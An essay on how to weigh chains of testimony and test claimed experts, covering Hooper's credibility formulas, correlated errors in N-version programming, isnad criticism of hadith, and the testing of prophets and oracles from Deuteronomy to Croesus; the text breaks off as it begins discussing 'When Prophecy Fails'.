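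Hooper's *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* rates reporters by their integrity and by their ability to understand and remember, much as hadith critics asked whether transmitters were upright and accurate. Hooper measures belief in money. Suppose someone hears that he has come into £1,200, but doubts the reporter enough to pay £200 to insure against the news being false. The report is then worth £1,000 to him, or five sixths of certainty.

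If a second, equally credible person passes on what the first one said, the listener has five sixths of five sixths of certainty. For a chain of n reporters who each have credibility p, the result is pⁿ. A report passed down an isnad of six people who each get nine reports in ten right therefore has a 0.9⁶ chance, or about 0.53, of reaching the listener undamaged. Hooper compares this decline to the way the present value of money falls the later it is due. At 6% interest, a sum payable in twelve years is worth about half as much today, and a report loses about half its certainty after passing through twelve reporters who each have a credibility of 100/106.

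Hooper then says the report is as likely to be false as true. That is too pessimistic, because the formula gives only the chance that nobody in the chain failed. If someone did fail, the report has lost its support but may still be true.

Witnesses who all speak directly to the listener have the opposite effect. The first gives five sixths of certainty and leaves one sixth missing. The second supplies five sixths of that missing sixth, so only one thirty-sixth remains. If each of n witnesses gives certainty p, together they give 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so three witnesses at five sixths give 215/216.

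Hooper combined the two formulas to defend old traditions. In his example, an oral report loses half its certainty after passing through twelve people in 240 years. If ten separate chains like this deliver the same report, its credibility rises to 1,023/1,024. Hooper supposes that a line of written copies loses certainty much more slowly, at only one part in 101 each century, so it would take about seven thousand years to lose half.

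*Mathematical Hadith Verification With Information Theory* (2019) applies similar reasoning to isnads. It illustrates its key constant with a value of 0.6, meaning that a report keeps 60% of its reliability each time it passes to another person. By Hooper's first formula, a report passed down a single chain of six would keep less than 5%. The scores depend heavily on this constant, but nobody measured it from known errors in transmission. One stated aim in choosing it was to produce scores that fit "educated intuitions", so the scores are of little use for correcting those intuitions.

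### What the second formula leaves out

Suppose ten people each answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, so that each has a one-half chance of being right. If all ten say yes, Hooper's second formula makes that answer 1,023/1,024 certain, although the ten have given no information. That figure is the chance, before anyone speaks, that at least one of them will be right. Once they all agree, they are either all right or all wrong, and for coin tossers these are equally likely. The formula works only if each witness either guarantees the fact or contributes nothing.

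A better calculation uses Bayes' rule, which starts from how likely the claim was before anyone testified:

odds after the testimony = prior odds × likelihood ratio of witness 1 × likelihood ratio of witness 2 × …

A witness's likelihood ratio is the chance of their testimony if the claim is true, divided by its chance if the claim is false. For someone who answers yes-or-no questions correctly nine times in ten, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. For someone who answers by tossing a coin, it is 1, so the testimony doesn't change the odds. Three independent witnesses with a ratio of 9 multiply the odds by 729. If the claim was as likely as not to begin with, it is now nearly certain. If its initial probability was one in a thousand, the odds become 729 to 999, and the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true. Hooper's formula gives 0.999 in both cases because it leaves out the prior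 odds.

The likelihood ratio also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. Suppose two honest witnesses would name the same tree nine times in ten, while two liars who had not discussed it would each pick one of ten trees at random and match one time in ten. A match would have multiplied the odds that the elders were honest by nine, but they named different trees, which divided those odds by nine. Agreement on an unexpected detail is therefore stronger evidence than agreement on yes or no, provided that nobody rehearsed the detail.

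### What a common source does

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the witnesses err independently. Suppose each of five witnesses errs with probability q = 0.1. If they are independent, the chance that all five err together is q⁵, or 0.00001. Now add a probability c = 0.1 that all five copied a single source, which errs as often as each of them would. The chance that they all err together becomes

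cq + (1 − c)q⁵ = 0.01 + 0.000009, or about 0.01.

Allowing a one-in-ten chance of copying has made a unanimous error a thousand times more likely. Almost all of the new probability comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of witnesses, so adding witnesses hardly reduces it.

The effect on the likelihood ratio is stranger. The table assumes a yes-or-no question and the same values of q and c.

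| Witnesses who all agree | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a 1-in-10 chance of a common source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 | 43 |
| 3 | 729 | 68 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 62 |
| 20 | about 12 billion billion | 20 |

When witnesses may have copied from a common source, five who all agree are slightly less convincing than three, and twenty are much less convincing. Twenty independent people who each err one time in ten would usually include at least one who was wrong, so if all twenty agree, the chance that they all copied rises from one in ten to almost one in two. A listener would do better to investigate the witnesses' sources than to look for more witnesses. Reducing the chance of a common source from one in ten to one in a hundred raises the ratio for five witnesses from 62 to almost 590. Historians of hadith face this problem when many isnads branch from one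 transmitter, the common link.

Averaging estimates has a similar limit. Unverifiable World's *Borrowed Judgment*, a chapter of an online book, retells how Francis Galton recorded about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox in 1906. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. If N judges make independent errors with variance σ² (a measure of their spread), the variance of their average is σ²/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N, which never falls below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.2, the average of any number of judges is no more accurate than the average of five independent ones.

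### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Computer engineers had a practical reason to find out how often people working independently make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output counts as correct. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Predictions of such systems' reliability, and some earlier experiments, were based on the assumption that the versions failed independently.

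Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before the experimenters accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

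Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates imply only about 127 if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. By Knight and Leveson's counts, a program picked at random failed on about 0.07% of all inputs, but on about 1.8% of the inputs where another randomly picked program had failed. If failures were independent, these two rates would be equal.

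About half of the faults the experimenters found occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so the students had not picked up these mistakes from their classmates. They also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Editors who treat shared errors in manuscripts as a sign of copying therefore have to choose errors that two scribes would be unlikely to make separately.

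Voting still helped. Since no more than eight programs ever failed together, a majority of all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

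A favourable result would not have settled the question for aircraft or reactors. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify it either. The method's cost long kept most programmers from trying it. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models write extra versions cheaply, although models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes.

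## Forged chains and the criticism of content

A famous hadith may have dozens of isnads, which look like dozens of witnesses. But if people took the report from a colleague and then named somebody else as their source, many of those isnads don't add an independent witness. Hadith critics knew about this trick and tried to catch it, but historians have argued since the late nineteenth century about how often they succeeded. The early evidence is thin. *First Century Sources for the Life of Muhammad* (Görke, Motzki and Schoeler 2012) notes that the surviving Muslim accounts of the Prophet's life date from at least 150 to 200 years after his death.

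### The case against the isnad

Ignaz Goldziher argued around 1890 that most hadith are evidence about the disputes of later Muslims, not about the Prophet. Joseph Schacht, Gautier Juynboll and Patricia Crone developed this into an argument about isnads. Little sets out and largely defends that argument in *The Hadith of ʿĀʾišah's Marital Age*, a 2022 Oxford thesis.

The argument begins with the isnad's late start in the 680s. Naming sources became a habit only after about 718. By then nearly all the Companions were dead, and so were the older Followers, the generation that had learned from them. A scholar in 740 who wanted to complete an isnad back to the Prophet could no longer ask the people concerned.

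Anyone who knew who had studied with whom could easily invent the missing names. This was not always fraud, since some people probably worked out an isnad from a family tree, or from the usual line of teachers in their town, and believed it.

People also had a growing reason to improve their isnads. Legal works of the mid-eighth century mostly cite Followers. Jurists around 800 preferred to cite Companions, and during the ninth century they wanted sayings from the Prophet himself. The same saying often survives in three versions, attributed to a Follower, a Companion and the Prophet, sometimes with identical wording. Schacht concluded that later transmitters had extended the isnads backwards, and he gave the rule that "the more perfect the isnād, the later the tradition."

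When two versions of a saying name different sources, the one with the less authoritative source is probably older. Someone who had a saying from the Prophet would have little reason to attribute it to a jurist in Kufa, but someone who had the jurist's opinion might well attribute it to the Prophet to give it more authority. A hadith with a good isnad isn't necessarily late, though, because it may have had that isnad from the start.

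Schacht also looked for hadith that were missing where one would expect them. Abu Hanifa, the leading jurist of Kufa, supported one of his rulings with the word of a Follower, but his pupil al-Shaybani could cite the Prophet for it. Schacht inferred that the saying attributed to the Prophet had appeared in the time between the two men. Al-Shaybani reasoned the same way when he said that his opponents in Medina would have produced a hadith in their favour if they had one.

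Crone argued that stories changed so much during the first century of oral retelling that nobody could recover the original, even if it existed. If so, hadiths could be false with almost no forgery, and a critic could correctly judge every transmitter honest and still accept words the Prophet never said. Little concludes that historians should presume a hadith unreliable until someone shows otherwise.

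### Replies to the sceptics

Sunni scholars had built their system of criticism to deal with forgery. On the traditional view, early Muslims did not ask for transmitters' names because they trusted the people around them. The Followers were also passing on what they had learned, so it is unsurprising that a Follower and the Prophet should say the same thing. If somebody had extended an isnad, critics could find out by comparing versions, though this would catch one person doing it more easily than a habit that most transmitters shared.

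In *Methods of Dating Early Legal Traditions*, Motzki (2012) places himself between the sceptics and those who largely trust the sources. He complains that sceptics dismiss isnads, texts and biographies as fictions before testing them. Elsewhere he distrusts arguments from silence because jurists did not always cite everything they knew, most early books are lost, and a scholar in Medina might not have heard what people taught in Kufa. Little accepts the last point, which Crone had already made, but thinks repeated silence within one town, from people who needed the hadith, is still good evidence.

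Ahmed El Shamsy suggests instead that the hadith existed but jurists made little use of them until al-Shafi'i's legal theory gave them decisive authority. That could explain why an early jurist cites no hadith at all. It explains Abu Hanifa less well, because he cited a Follower when he could supposedly have cited the Prophet.

Motzki's best positive evidence comes from a large collection by Abd al-Razzaq, who died in 827. One of its main sources, Ibn Jurayj of Mecca, names more than a hundred informants but takes most of his material from two. He also gives his own opinions and admits when he is unsure of a text. A forger looking for authority would have little reason to do either. P. J. Gledhill objected that reports from one of the two informants, Ata, look quite different in another collection. By Motzki's account, though, Gledhill compared only features such as the proportion of reports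 with isnads, so his objection doesn't address the admissions of doubt. Those admissions are good evidence for what people taught in Mecca in the early eighth century, but that is still about a hundred years after the Prophet.

### The common link

When all the isnads of a hadith are drawn on a single sheet, they often form a tree. The ninth-century compilers are at the tips, and the branches run back through their teachers until they all meet in one transmitter, called the common link, who was usually active in the eighth century. Usually only a single line of names connects the common link to the Prophet.

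Schacht and Juynboll thought that the common link put the hadith into circulation and made up the line leading back to the Prophet. Motzki thinks that common links were the first people to collect reports systematically and teach them to classes. A teacher with many students produces many branches, and if he names one informant, a single line leads back from him, so the shape of the tree fits both explanations equally well.

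Both sides hold that the common link probably chose the wording, and Little quotes Motzki conceding that a collector may never have asked his informant for a source and "simply inserted the name that to him seemed most likely." They disagree mainly about whether the common link got the content from someone older, which the isnads alone can't settle.

Michael Cook and Norman Calder went further than Schacht. They held that a common link need not be the origin of a hadith, as Masrur (2017) explains in *Neo-Skeptisisme Michael Cook dan Norman Calder terhadap Hadis Nabi Muhammad*. Suppose a man invents a saying and credits it to a famous dead teacher. A colleague likes the saying but would rather not cite someone his own age, so he credits the teacher too, and a third man does the same. A century later, three isnads share a teacher who never heard the saying. Historians call this the spread of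 isnads.

### Comparing isnads with wording

Motzki, Gregor Schoeler and Andreas Görke developed a way to test whether a common link is real. They called it isnad-cum-matn analysis, because it compares the isnads with the matn (content). It has four steps:

1. Collect every surviving version of the hadith.
2. Sort the versions into families by their wording, ignoring the isnads.
3. Sort them again by their isnads, grouping those that pass through the same student of the common link.
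4. See whether the two sets of groups match.

Suppose a teacher tells a story, A, to three students. The first adds a detail B when he retells it, the second adds C and the third adds D. Versions attributed to the first student should contain A and B, but not C or D. If each student's versions follow this pattern, the isnads are probably accurate as far back as the teacher, and A is roughly what he taught. If B appears in a single version attributed to the second student, somebody probably borrowed it from the first student's version.

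Christopher Melchert, who supervised Little's thesis, sees a paradox. The students must have been careless enough to change the story, yet everyone after them must have been careful enough to preserve the changes. Little replies that this is roughly what happened. Transmission was loose in the eighth century and became much more exact around 800, when people normally began to write hadith down. He admits that this is a "pyrrhic victory", because if the common links' students were careless, the people before the common links were probably even more careless.

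Melchert also points out that the spread of isnads could produce matching groups, since people who copy an invented saying will share both its wording and its supposed source. Motzki and Herbert Berg answer that widespread borrowing would go in every direction and leave no clear pattern, whereas researchers keep finding matches. This is a good reason to trust the method on average, but it gives much less assurance about any one hadith.

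Little criticizes how Motzki used the method. In one hadith, the Companion Abu Qatada lets a cat drink from the water he is about to wash with and says the Prophet allowed it. Motzki took the differences between versions as a sign that several people had remembered the event separately. Little notes that most versions tell the story in the same six steps and nearly all use the same verb for tilting the vessel. Someone who copies a story after hearing it also changes it, so differences alone do not show that the versions are independent.

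### The hadith of Aisha's age

Little's thesis applies a stricter version of the method to a hadith about the Prophet's wife Aisha. In one version that al-Bukhari collected, the Prophet married her when she was six and she went to live with him at nine. Little (2023), in *A Summary of my PhD Research on the Aisha Hadith*, describes finding more than 200 versions, translating them all and compiling a biographical dictionary of everyone in their isnads. He then compared wording with isnads in both directions, and could reconstruct versions taught by eleven common links. These are the earliest five:

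| Common link | Died | Where he taught | Aisha's age in his version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhammad ibn Amr | 761–763 | Medina, then Iraq | Married at six, consummated at nine |
| Isma'il ibn Abi Khalid | 763–764 | Kufa | Married at seven, consummated at nine |
| Hisham ibn Urwa | 763–765 | Medina, then Iraq | Married at six or seven, consummated at nine |
| al-A'mash (a doubtful case) | 764–766 | Kufa | Married at nine |
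| Isra'il ibn Yunus | 776–779 | Kufa | Married at six, consummated at nine |

The versions attributed to earlier people, including Aisha, did not form families of their own. They contradicted each other or seemed to be borrowed from the common links in the table. The method therefore traces the hadith only as far back as the middle of the eighth century, about eighty years after Aisha's death.

Little goes further by comparing the versions' wording and where they circulated. All the versions share a basic formula, which suggests a single origin. People could have produced the other versions from Hisham's vague "six or seven" by dropping or confusing numbers, but the reverse is less likely. The early common links all taught in Iraq, and the hadith is missing from the early law books of Medina, where it would have been useful in debates about marrying off young girls. Little concludes that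 Hisham first circulated it in Kufa between 754 and 765, probably to defend Aisha, his great-aunt, against early Shi'i hostility. He also finds that medieval critics accepted some versions without looking closely at where they came from.

Defenders of the hadith point to its many isnads, but Little answers this well by showing that many of them carry wording borrowed from other versions. His claim that Hisham created the hadith is easier to doubt. Hisham said he got it from his father Urwa, who was Aisha's nephew. Much of the evidence would look the same if the hadith were a family memory that Hisham first taught publicly in Iraq.

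The silence in Medina counts against that possibility, but Little must also account for four transmissions that seem to come from Medina. One is easy to dismiss because the student was reportedly born after Hisham died. Another student, Ibn Abi al-Zinad, was still in Medina shortly before Hisham's death, so Little has to suppose that someone misreported where the hadith came from. The evidence that the surviving wording dates to the mid-eighth century is much stronger than the evidence that the hadith was invented.

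### Testing the method on prophecies

Many hadith predict wars, rebellions and the coming of the Antichrist. If one of them closely describes an event from 750, a historian will usually assume that someone composed it around then. That date does not depend on the isnads, so historians can use it to test the accuracy of common-link dating.

In 1992 Cook tested common-link dating on three traditions about the end of the world. He dated each from the events it seemed to mention, then again from its common link. *Eschatology and the Dating of Tradition*, Toprak and Çetin's Turkish translation of the study, reports that the common-link theory did not perform well. Three cases are very few, but almost nobody had tried the method on traditions that could be dated independently.

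Görke re-examined the question in an essay in Berg's collection *Method and Theory* (2003). Little describes how Görke treated one tradition whose isnads meet in Qatada of Basra, who died in 735. Its content seemed to date from a generation before Qatada. A single isnad in one collection traced the tradition to an older man, Mujahid, who could have invented it, but Görke thought somebody might have added that isnad later. He concluded that Qatada was responsible for the tradition "in the form we have it" and may have used older material.

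This reading of the case is sensible, but it makes the method harder to refute. If a common link dates only the wording, the content can be older without the method being wrong. The method would still clearly fail if the common link had died before the event.

*Revisiting the ʿĪsawiyyah Hadith* (Little, 2024) gives an example of forged chains. In this hadith, the Prophet says that his family will suffer until people with black banners come from the East and hand power to one of its members. The Abbasids, who belonged to the Prophet's wider clan, took power in 750 with an army from the east that marched under black banners. The isnads converge on a common link, Ibrahim al-Nakha'i, who died in 714. Little thinks that the real author was Yazid ibn Abi Ziyad, who lived through the Abbasid takeover, and that others later borrowed the hadith and gave it isnads that bypassed him.

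A Muslim who believes that God showed the Prophet the future has no reason to accept this dating. Historians reply that the clear and specific predictions in hadith concern events that happened before scholars compiled the great collections, when people could still add to the hadith.

Sometimes the supposedly known answer is uncertain. In 2022 Little argued that the Syrian scholar al-Awza'i had created a hadith in which 70,000 Jews of Isfahan follow the Antichrist. He read it as a response to a Jewish messianic movement there that probably rebelled after 754. Critics on Twitter then pointed to related versions whose chains ran through al-Awza'i's teacher Yahya, who had died by 750. Little now traces the material to Yahya and still connects it with the movement, whose beginnings medieval sources date anywhere from around 700 to the 740s. When both dates can shift this much, a match between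 a hadith and an event is weak evidence for either date.

### Did the critics read the content?

Goldziher also accused the critics of looking only at isnads. He wrote that they had "no feeling for even the crudest anachronisms" if the isnad was sound, and most Western scholars agreed. Brown (2008), in *How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism*, argues that the critics did judge content but presented their verdicts as judgements on isnads and transmitters.

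One of his examples is a hadith that the signs of the Day of Judgement would come after the year 200 of the Muslim calendar (815–816 CE). Al-Bukhari rejected it because the two hundred years had passed and no signs had appeared, and he used the hadith to show that one of its transmitters was unreliable. In another hadith, the Prophet forbids people to break up Muslim coins. Al-Bukhari quoted an earlier scholar's objection that Muslims had no coins of their own until a governor minted them decades after the Prophet's death. Goldziher thought the critics could not see this kind of anachronism.

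Brown attributes the disguise to the critics' quarrel with Muslim rationalists, who wanted reason to decide which hadith to accept. Hadith scholars answered that reason was unreliable and that Muslims should follow what the Prophet had said, as the isnads established it. They could hardly admit to rejecting hadith because the content made no sense, so they wrote "not corroborated" instead. Al-Bukhari used this phrase for a hadith promising forgiveness to pilgrims who set out from Jerusalem. He objected that the Prophet had fixed other starting points, and said nothing against the narrator.

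To show that early critics commonly judged content, Brown compares early books about unreliable transmitters with later books of forged hadith, in which scholars openly criticise content. Many of the same hadith appear in both. But the later scholars took much of their material from the earlier books, so some overlap was inevitable, and unreliable people may have told more absurd stories. The cases where early critics explicitly objected to content are better evidence. They prove that these critics sometimes judged content, though not how often.

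Open rules for judging content came later. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi, who died in 1071, listed four signs of a false report:

- It contradicts reason.
- It contradicts the Qur'an, a well-established practice of the Prophet, or a report that Muslims agree is authentic.
- It concerns something so essential that God would have ensured its certain transmission.
- It describes an event so public that many people would have reported it.

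These rules came from the rationalists, and Brown has not found al-Khatib using them on any hadith about the Prophet.

All four depend heavily on what the critic already believes. Al-Bukhari rejected a report that the Prophet would be the fourth to plead for Muslims on the Day of Judgement, because it was "known" that he would be the first. A modern historian might instead think the report is old, because later Muslims had little reason to invent one that ranked their Prophet fourth. The critic's test removes the reports that would show whether earlier Muslims believed something different.

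Checking whether a report contradicts itself seems safer. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj dismissed a transmitter who said that each of five chapters was worth a quarter of the Qur'an, which adds up to more than the whole. Even this check assumes that the values were meant to be added, and rewards for reciting chapters need not work that way.

Al-Bukhari's objection to the hadith about the year 200 depended least on his beliefs, because anyone alive in 850 could see that the date had passed. Al-Hakim al-Naysaburi, who died in 1014, still declared the hadith authentic. If critics discard predictions because they failed, nobody can use the rest to find out how often a prophet was right.

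## Judging prophets by whether their predictions came true

To find out how often a prophet is right, someone has to write down each prediction before the outcome is known, and keep the record of those that fail. A rule in the law of Moses needs no such record, because it treats a single failure as decisive. In *Deuteronomy 18*, God promises to send the Israelites prophets and threatens to hold to account anyone who ignores them. A prophet who speaks in God's name without God's command must die. If what a prophet announces in God's name does not happen, God did not send the message.

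Judging a prophet by whether his predictions come true is an outcome test. Hearers can apply it without knowing how prophecy works, just as Goldman's novice can see whether a predicted eclipse happens without knowing astronomy. A failed prediction shows that the message was false, but a successful one may be luck. Deuteronomy 13 tells people to reject even a prophet whose sign comes true if he then urges them to worship other gods.

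The test can also come too late to be useful. A king who asks whether to attack this spring will learn whether the prophet was right only after the battle. He cannot safely ignore all prophets until they have proved themselves, because God punishes those who ignore a real one. Unless the prophet has made earlier predictions, the test cannot help the king decide whether to fight.

### Jeremiah against Hananiah

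Around 594 BCE, Judah was subject to King Nebuchadnezzar of Babylon, who had carried off many of its people and the vessels of the Jerusalem temple. The prophet Jeremiah wore a wooden yoke to show that Judah should submit. In *Jeremiah 28*, a rival prophet, Hananiah, announces in the temple that God has broken Babylon's yoke and will return the vessels within two years. Both men speak in God's name, and the priests and people listening have to decide whether to keep obeying Babylon.

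Jeremiah first says "Amen!" and hopes that Hananiah is right. Then, in the US Catholic bishops' translation, he points out that earlier prophets foretold war, disaster and pestilence. He says that people can recognise a prophet of peace as truly sent by God only when the prophecy comes true.

Jeremiah does not explain why a prophet of peace should bear a heavier burden of proof. One possible reason is that a prophet who promises quick relief pleases the audience, and so has more to gain by making it up. Another is that wrongly trusting Hananiah could do more harm than wrongly doubting him. If the people waited two years and he turned out to be right, they would have paid tribute a little longer than necessary, but if they rebelled and he was wrong, they could lose the city. Neither reason shows that gloomy prophets are more accurate, and in other situations a false warning can do more harm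 than false reassurance.

Hananiah takes the yoke from Jeremiah's neck and breaks it. Jeremiah later returns with a message that God has replaced it with an iron one, and tells Hananiah that he will die within the year. In the ending that the Posen Library's *A Contest between True and False Prophets* reprints, Hananiah dies in the seventh month, two months after the argument. The audience can therefore check Jeremiah's prediction long before the two years Hananiah gave for his own are up.

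The story is much weaker evidence for a modern reader, because it comes from a book about Jeremiah whose compilers knew that Babylon had later destroyed Jerusalem, and Hananiah's supporters left no book. As with the hadith about the black banners, somebody could have added or improved the prediction afterwards.

People could also tamper with the outcome. The notes to an annotated edition of Maimonides, *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10*, retell a story from the Jerusalem Talmud in which Jeremiah has predicted that Hananiah will die within the year. Hananiah is dying on the year's last day, and he orders his sons to hide his death for a day so that Jeremiah will seem wrong. The story may have begun as an explanation of why the Bible says Hananiah died that year but in the seventh month, when the Jewish new year has already begun.

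### Maimonides on threats and promises

Moses Maimonides, a jurist and philosopher who died in 1204, turned these passages into a procedure. In *Yesodei haTorah* ("Foundations of the Torah"), he tells Jews to test a new prophet by asking for predictions and waiting to see whether they come true, not by asking him to split the sea or raise the dead. If the prophet gets even a small detail wrong, he is false.

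Maimonides also wants a prophet to be tested many times. Elsewhere he writes that one or two fulfilled prophecies do not settle whether someone is a prophet. A later commentary, the *Turei Even*, set the required number at three, but according to the notes in the annotated edition, Maimonides probably wanted more.

His reason is that diviners and astrologers are sometimes right too. He compares their predictions to chaff with some wheat mixed in, and a prophet's to wheat alone. A few correct predictions therefore can't distinguish a prophet from a diviner, so the examiner has to look for a failure. This standard suits someone who claims to pass on the words of God, but every doctor and most transmitters of hadith would fail it.

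The book of Jonah is a hard case for judging prophets by whether their predictions came true. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent, God spares the city, and the prediction fails. Read literally, the rule in Deuteronomy would make Jonah a false prophet, although the Bible treats him as a true one.

Maimonides solves this by treating threats and promises differently. God is merciful and may withdraw a threat, so a disaster that doesn't happen doesn't prove the prophet false. But God never withdraws a good decree, so a failed promise does. On this reading, Jeremiah was telling Hananiah that, of the two of them, only Hananiah had made a prediction that could prove him false. In *Testing Prophecy*, published by The Rabbi Sacks Legacy, the former British chief rabbi Jonathan Sacks likewise concludes that Jonah was wrong to think he had failed, and that people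 can test a prophet only on a hopeful prediction.

Maimonides saw that someone could excuse a failed promise too, by saying that the people had not deserved it. The patriarch Jacob feared that he had lost God's promised protection by sinning. Maimonides answers that God made that promise to Jacob privately, and that God always keeps a promise a prophet has announced publicly, because otherwise people would have no way to test prophets. He openly starts from the need for a test and works out which predictions must be firm enough to provide one.

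The exemption for threats makes sense when a warning changes what people do. If a doctor tells a smoker to stop or die within five years, and the smoker stops and lives, the doctor was not wrong. But we can check whether the smoker stopped. Maimonides requires no such check, because God may also postpone a punishment. A prophet who predicts only disaster can therefore never fail the test. Even Jeremiah's prediction of Hananiah's death was a threat, so Hananiah could have lived to old age without refuting him.

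Maimonides also says that once a prophet has been right time after time, people may not go on testing him or doubting his prophecy. If an established prophet vouches for someone, as Moses did for Joshua, they must accept that person without a test. Goldman's novices similarly extend trust from proven experts to their students. Once testing stops, nobody may notice if the prophet's accuracy declines, and people who trust an AI system in stages face the same risk.

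### How Croesus tested seven oracles

In the 540s BCE, Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, wanted to know whether to attack the growing power of Persia. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, in *Herodotus, Selections, Part I*, Croesus first tested the oracles he might consult. He sent messengers from his capital, Sardis, to six oracles in the Greek world, including Delphi, and to the oracle of Ammon in Libya. On the hundredth day after leaving, each messenger was to ask what Croesus was doing at that moment and write down the answer.

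When the day came, Croesus chopped up a lamb and a tortoise and cooked both in one pot, which was made of bronze, as was its lid. The priestess at Delphi, the Pythia, had said in verse that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb, with bronze below and above. Croesus accepted Delphi's answer at once. He also accepted the answer from the oracle of Amphiaraus, though Herodotus does not know what it was. Nobody recorded what the other five oracles had said.

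This was a well-designed known-answer test. Croesus chose something that nobody would guess, and he chose it after the messengers had left, so they could not give it away. No spy could have carried the news from Sardis to Delphi in a day. He also had the answers written down, which made them harder to change later.

He then gave Delphi enormous presents, including 117 bricks of gold and gold alloy, and asked both oracles whether to march against Persia. Both answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He also asked Delphi how long his monarchy would last, and the Pythia told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes. This reassured Croesus. He attacked, fought one drawn battle, went home and lost Sardis to the Persian king Cyrus after a siege of fourteen days.

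When Croesus complained, the Pythia replied that he should have asked whose empire she meant. She said the mule she had warned him about was Cyrus, who had a Median mother and a Persian father of lower rank. Croesus agreed that the mistake was his.

#### What he got wrong

Croesus ran only one trial. Another round of messengers would have cost him little compared with the gold he gave Delphi, and it would have shown whether the oracle could answer correctly again.

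Croesus also tested the oracles on a very different question from the one he cared about. To know what is in a pot in Sardis, an oracle has to perceive a distant event in the present, but to advise on the war, it has to know the future, or at least understand the strength of two armies. An oracle might be able to do the first and not the second. A hospital that tests doctors on old lung scans avoids this mistake by giving them the same kind of problem they will face with new patients.

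The oracle's answer was also ambiguous. When one great empire attacks another, a great empire will probably fall, whichever side wins. The prediction could have failed, since both kings might have gone home for good after the drawn battle. But it would have come true whether Croesus won or lost, so it gave him almost no information about which would happen. Hananiah took a greater risk when he predicted that the temple vessels would be returned within two years.

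Croesus also made no allowance for luck, although he had asked seven oracles. If each of n oracles guesses independently, with a chance p of being right, Hooper's second formula gives the chance that at least one passes:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one guesser passes | At least one of 7 passes | At least one of 100 passes | At least one of 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | almost certain | almost certain |
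| 1 in 20 | 30% | 99% | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 10% | 63% |

If Croesus had asked a yes-or-no question, at least one of seven guessers would almost certainly have been right. But a guesser's chance of naming both the tortoise and the lamb was surely well below one in a thousand, so luck is a much poorer explanation for the Pythia's answer. If she really gave it, trickery is more likely than luck. It is even more likely that the story improved over time. Herodotus wrote about a century later and describes the gifts on display at Delphi, where people had good reason to tell visitors that their oracle had earned the gifts.

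Repeating the test, as Maimonides demanded, makes it much harder to pass by luck. A guesser with a one-in-twenty chance on each question has one chance in 8,000 of getting three right in a row, and the chance that any of seven guessers will do it is less than one in a thousand. But among a thousand guessers, the chance that at least one gets all three right is about 12%, so an examiner with many candidates needs more trials. Anyone who hears about a successful prophet therefore needs to know how many others tried.

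### Can a prophecy fail?

Classicists have usually asked how the Greeks kept believing in oracles that must often have been wrong. Thomas Harrison, for example, describes excuses improvised by people who consulted oracles, such as that they had misunderstood the answer or that its time had not yet come. Daniel Crosby, in *The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2025), thinks this approach confuses a prophecy with an interpretation of it. He argues that only the expectations people form from a prophecy can fail, and that believers then find the prophecy true in some other way.

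People who wait to see whether a prophecy comes true may find that it does so in a way they didn't expect. The Pythia told the Spartans that they would measure the plain of Tegea with a rope, so they marched there carrying chains for the people they planned to enslave. They lost the battle, and those who were captured measured the plain as they worked its fields, wearing the chains they had brought.

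Believers may also decide that the prophecy will come true later. In 1960 members of an American group, the Church of the True Word, spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear war. When they came out, they concluded that their messages had never given a date.

Believers may also think that something prevented the predicted event. The leader of a Japanese group, the Pana-Wave Laboratory, promised that flying saucers would rescue believers before a disaster in 2005. The group then announced that all 21 saucers had crashed into the sea for lack of food and fuel.

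Crosby is persuasive about how believers think, and right that even "It will rain tomorrow" depends on shared assumptions about where, when and how much. But for someone who needs advice, that is a reason to agree on those assumptions beforehand. A prophecy that can fit any outcome gives no guidance until somebody interprets it, and the interpretation can be wrong.

William Miller, an American preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in 1843. Crosby points out that the failed prediction disproved Miller's reading of the Bible, not the Bible itself. The outcome was still a useful test of Miller's reliability as an interpreter.

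### When Prophecy Fails

The best-known study of how believers respond to failed predictions is *When Prophecy Fails*, which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter published in 1956. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

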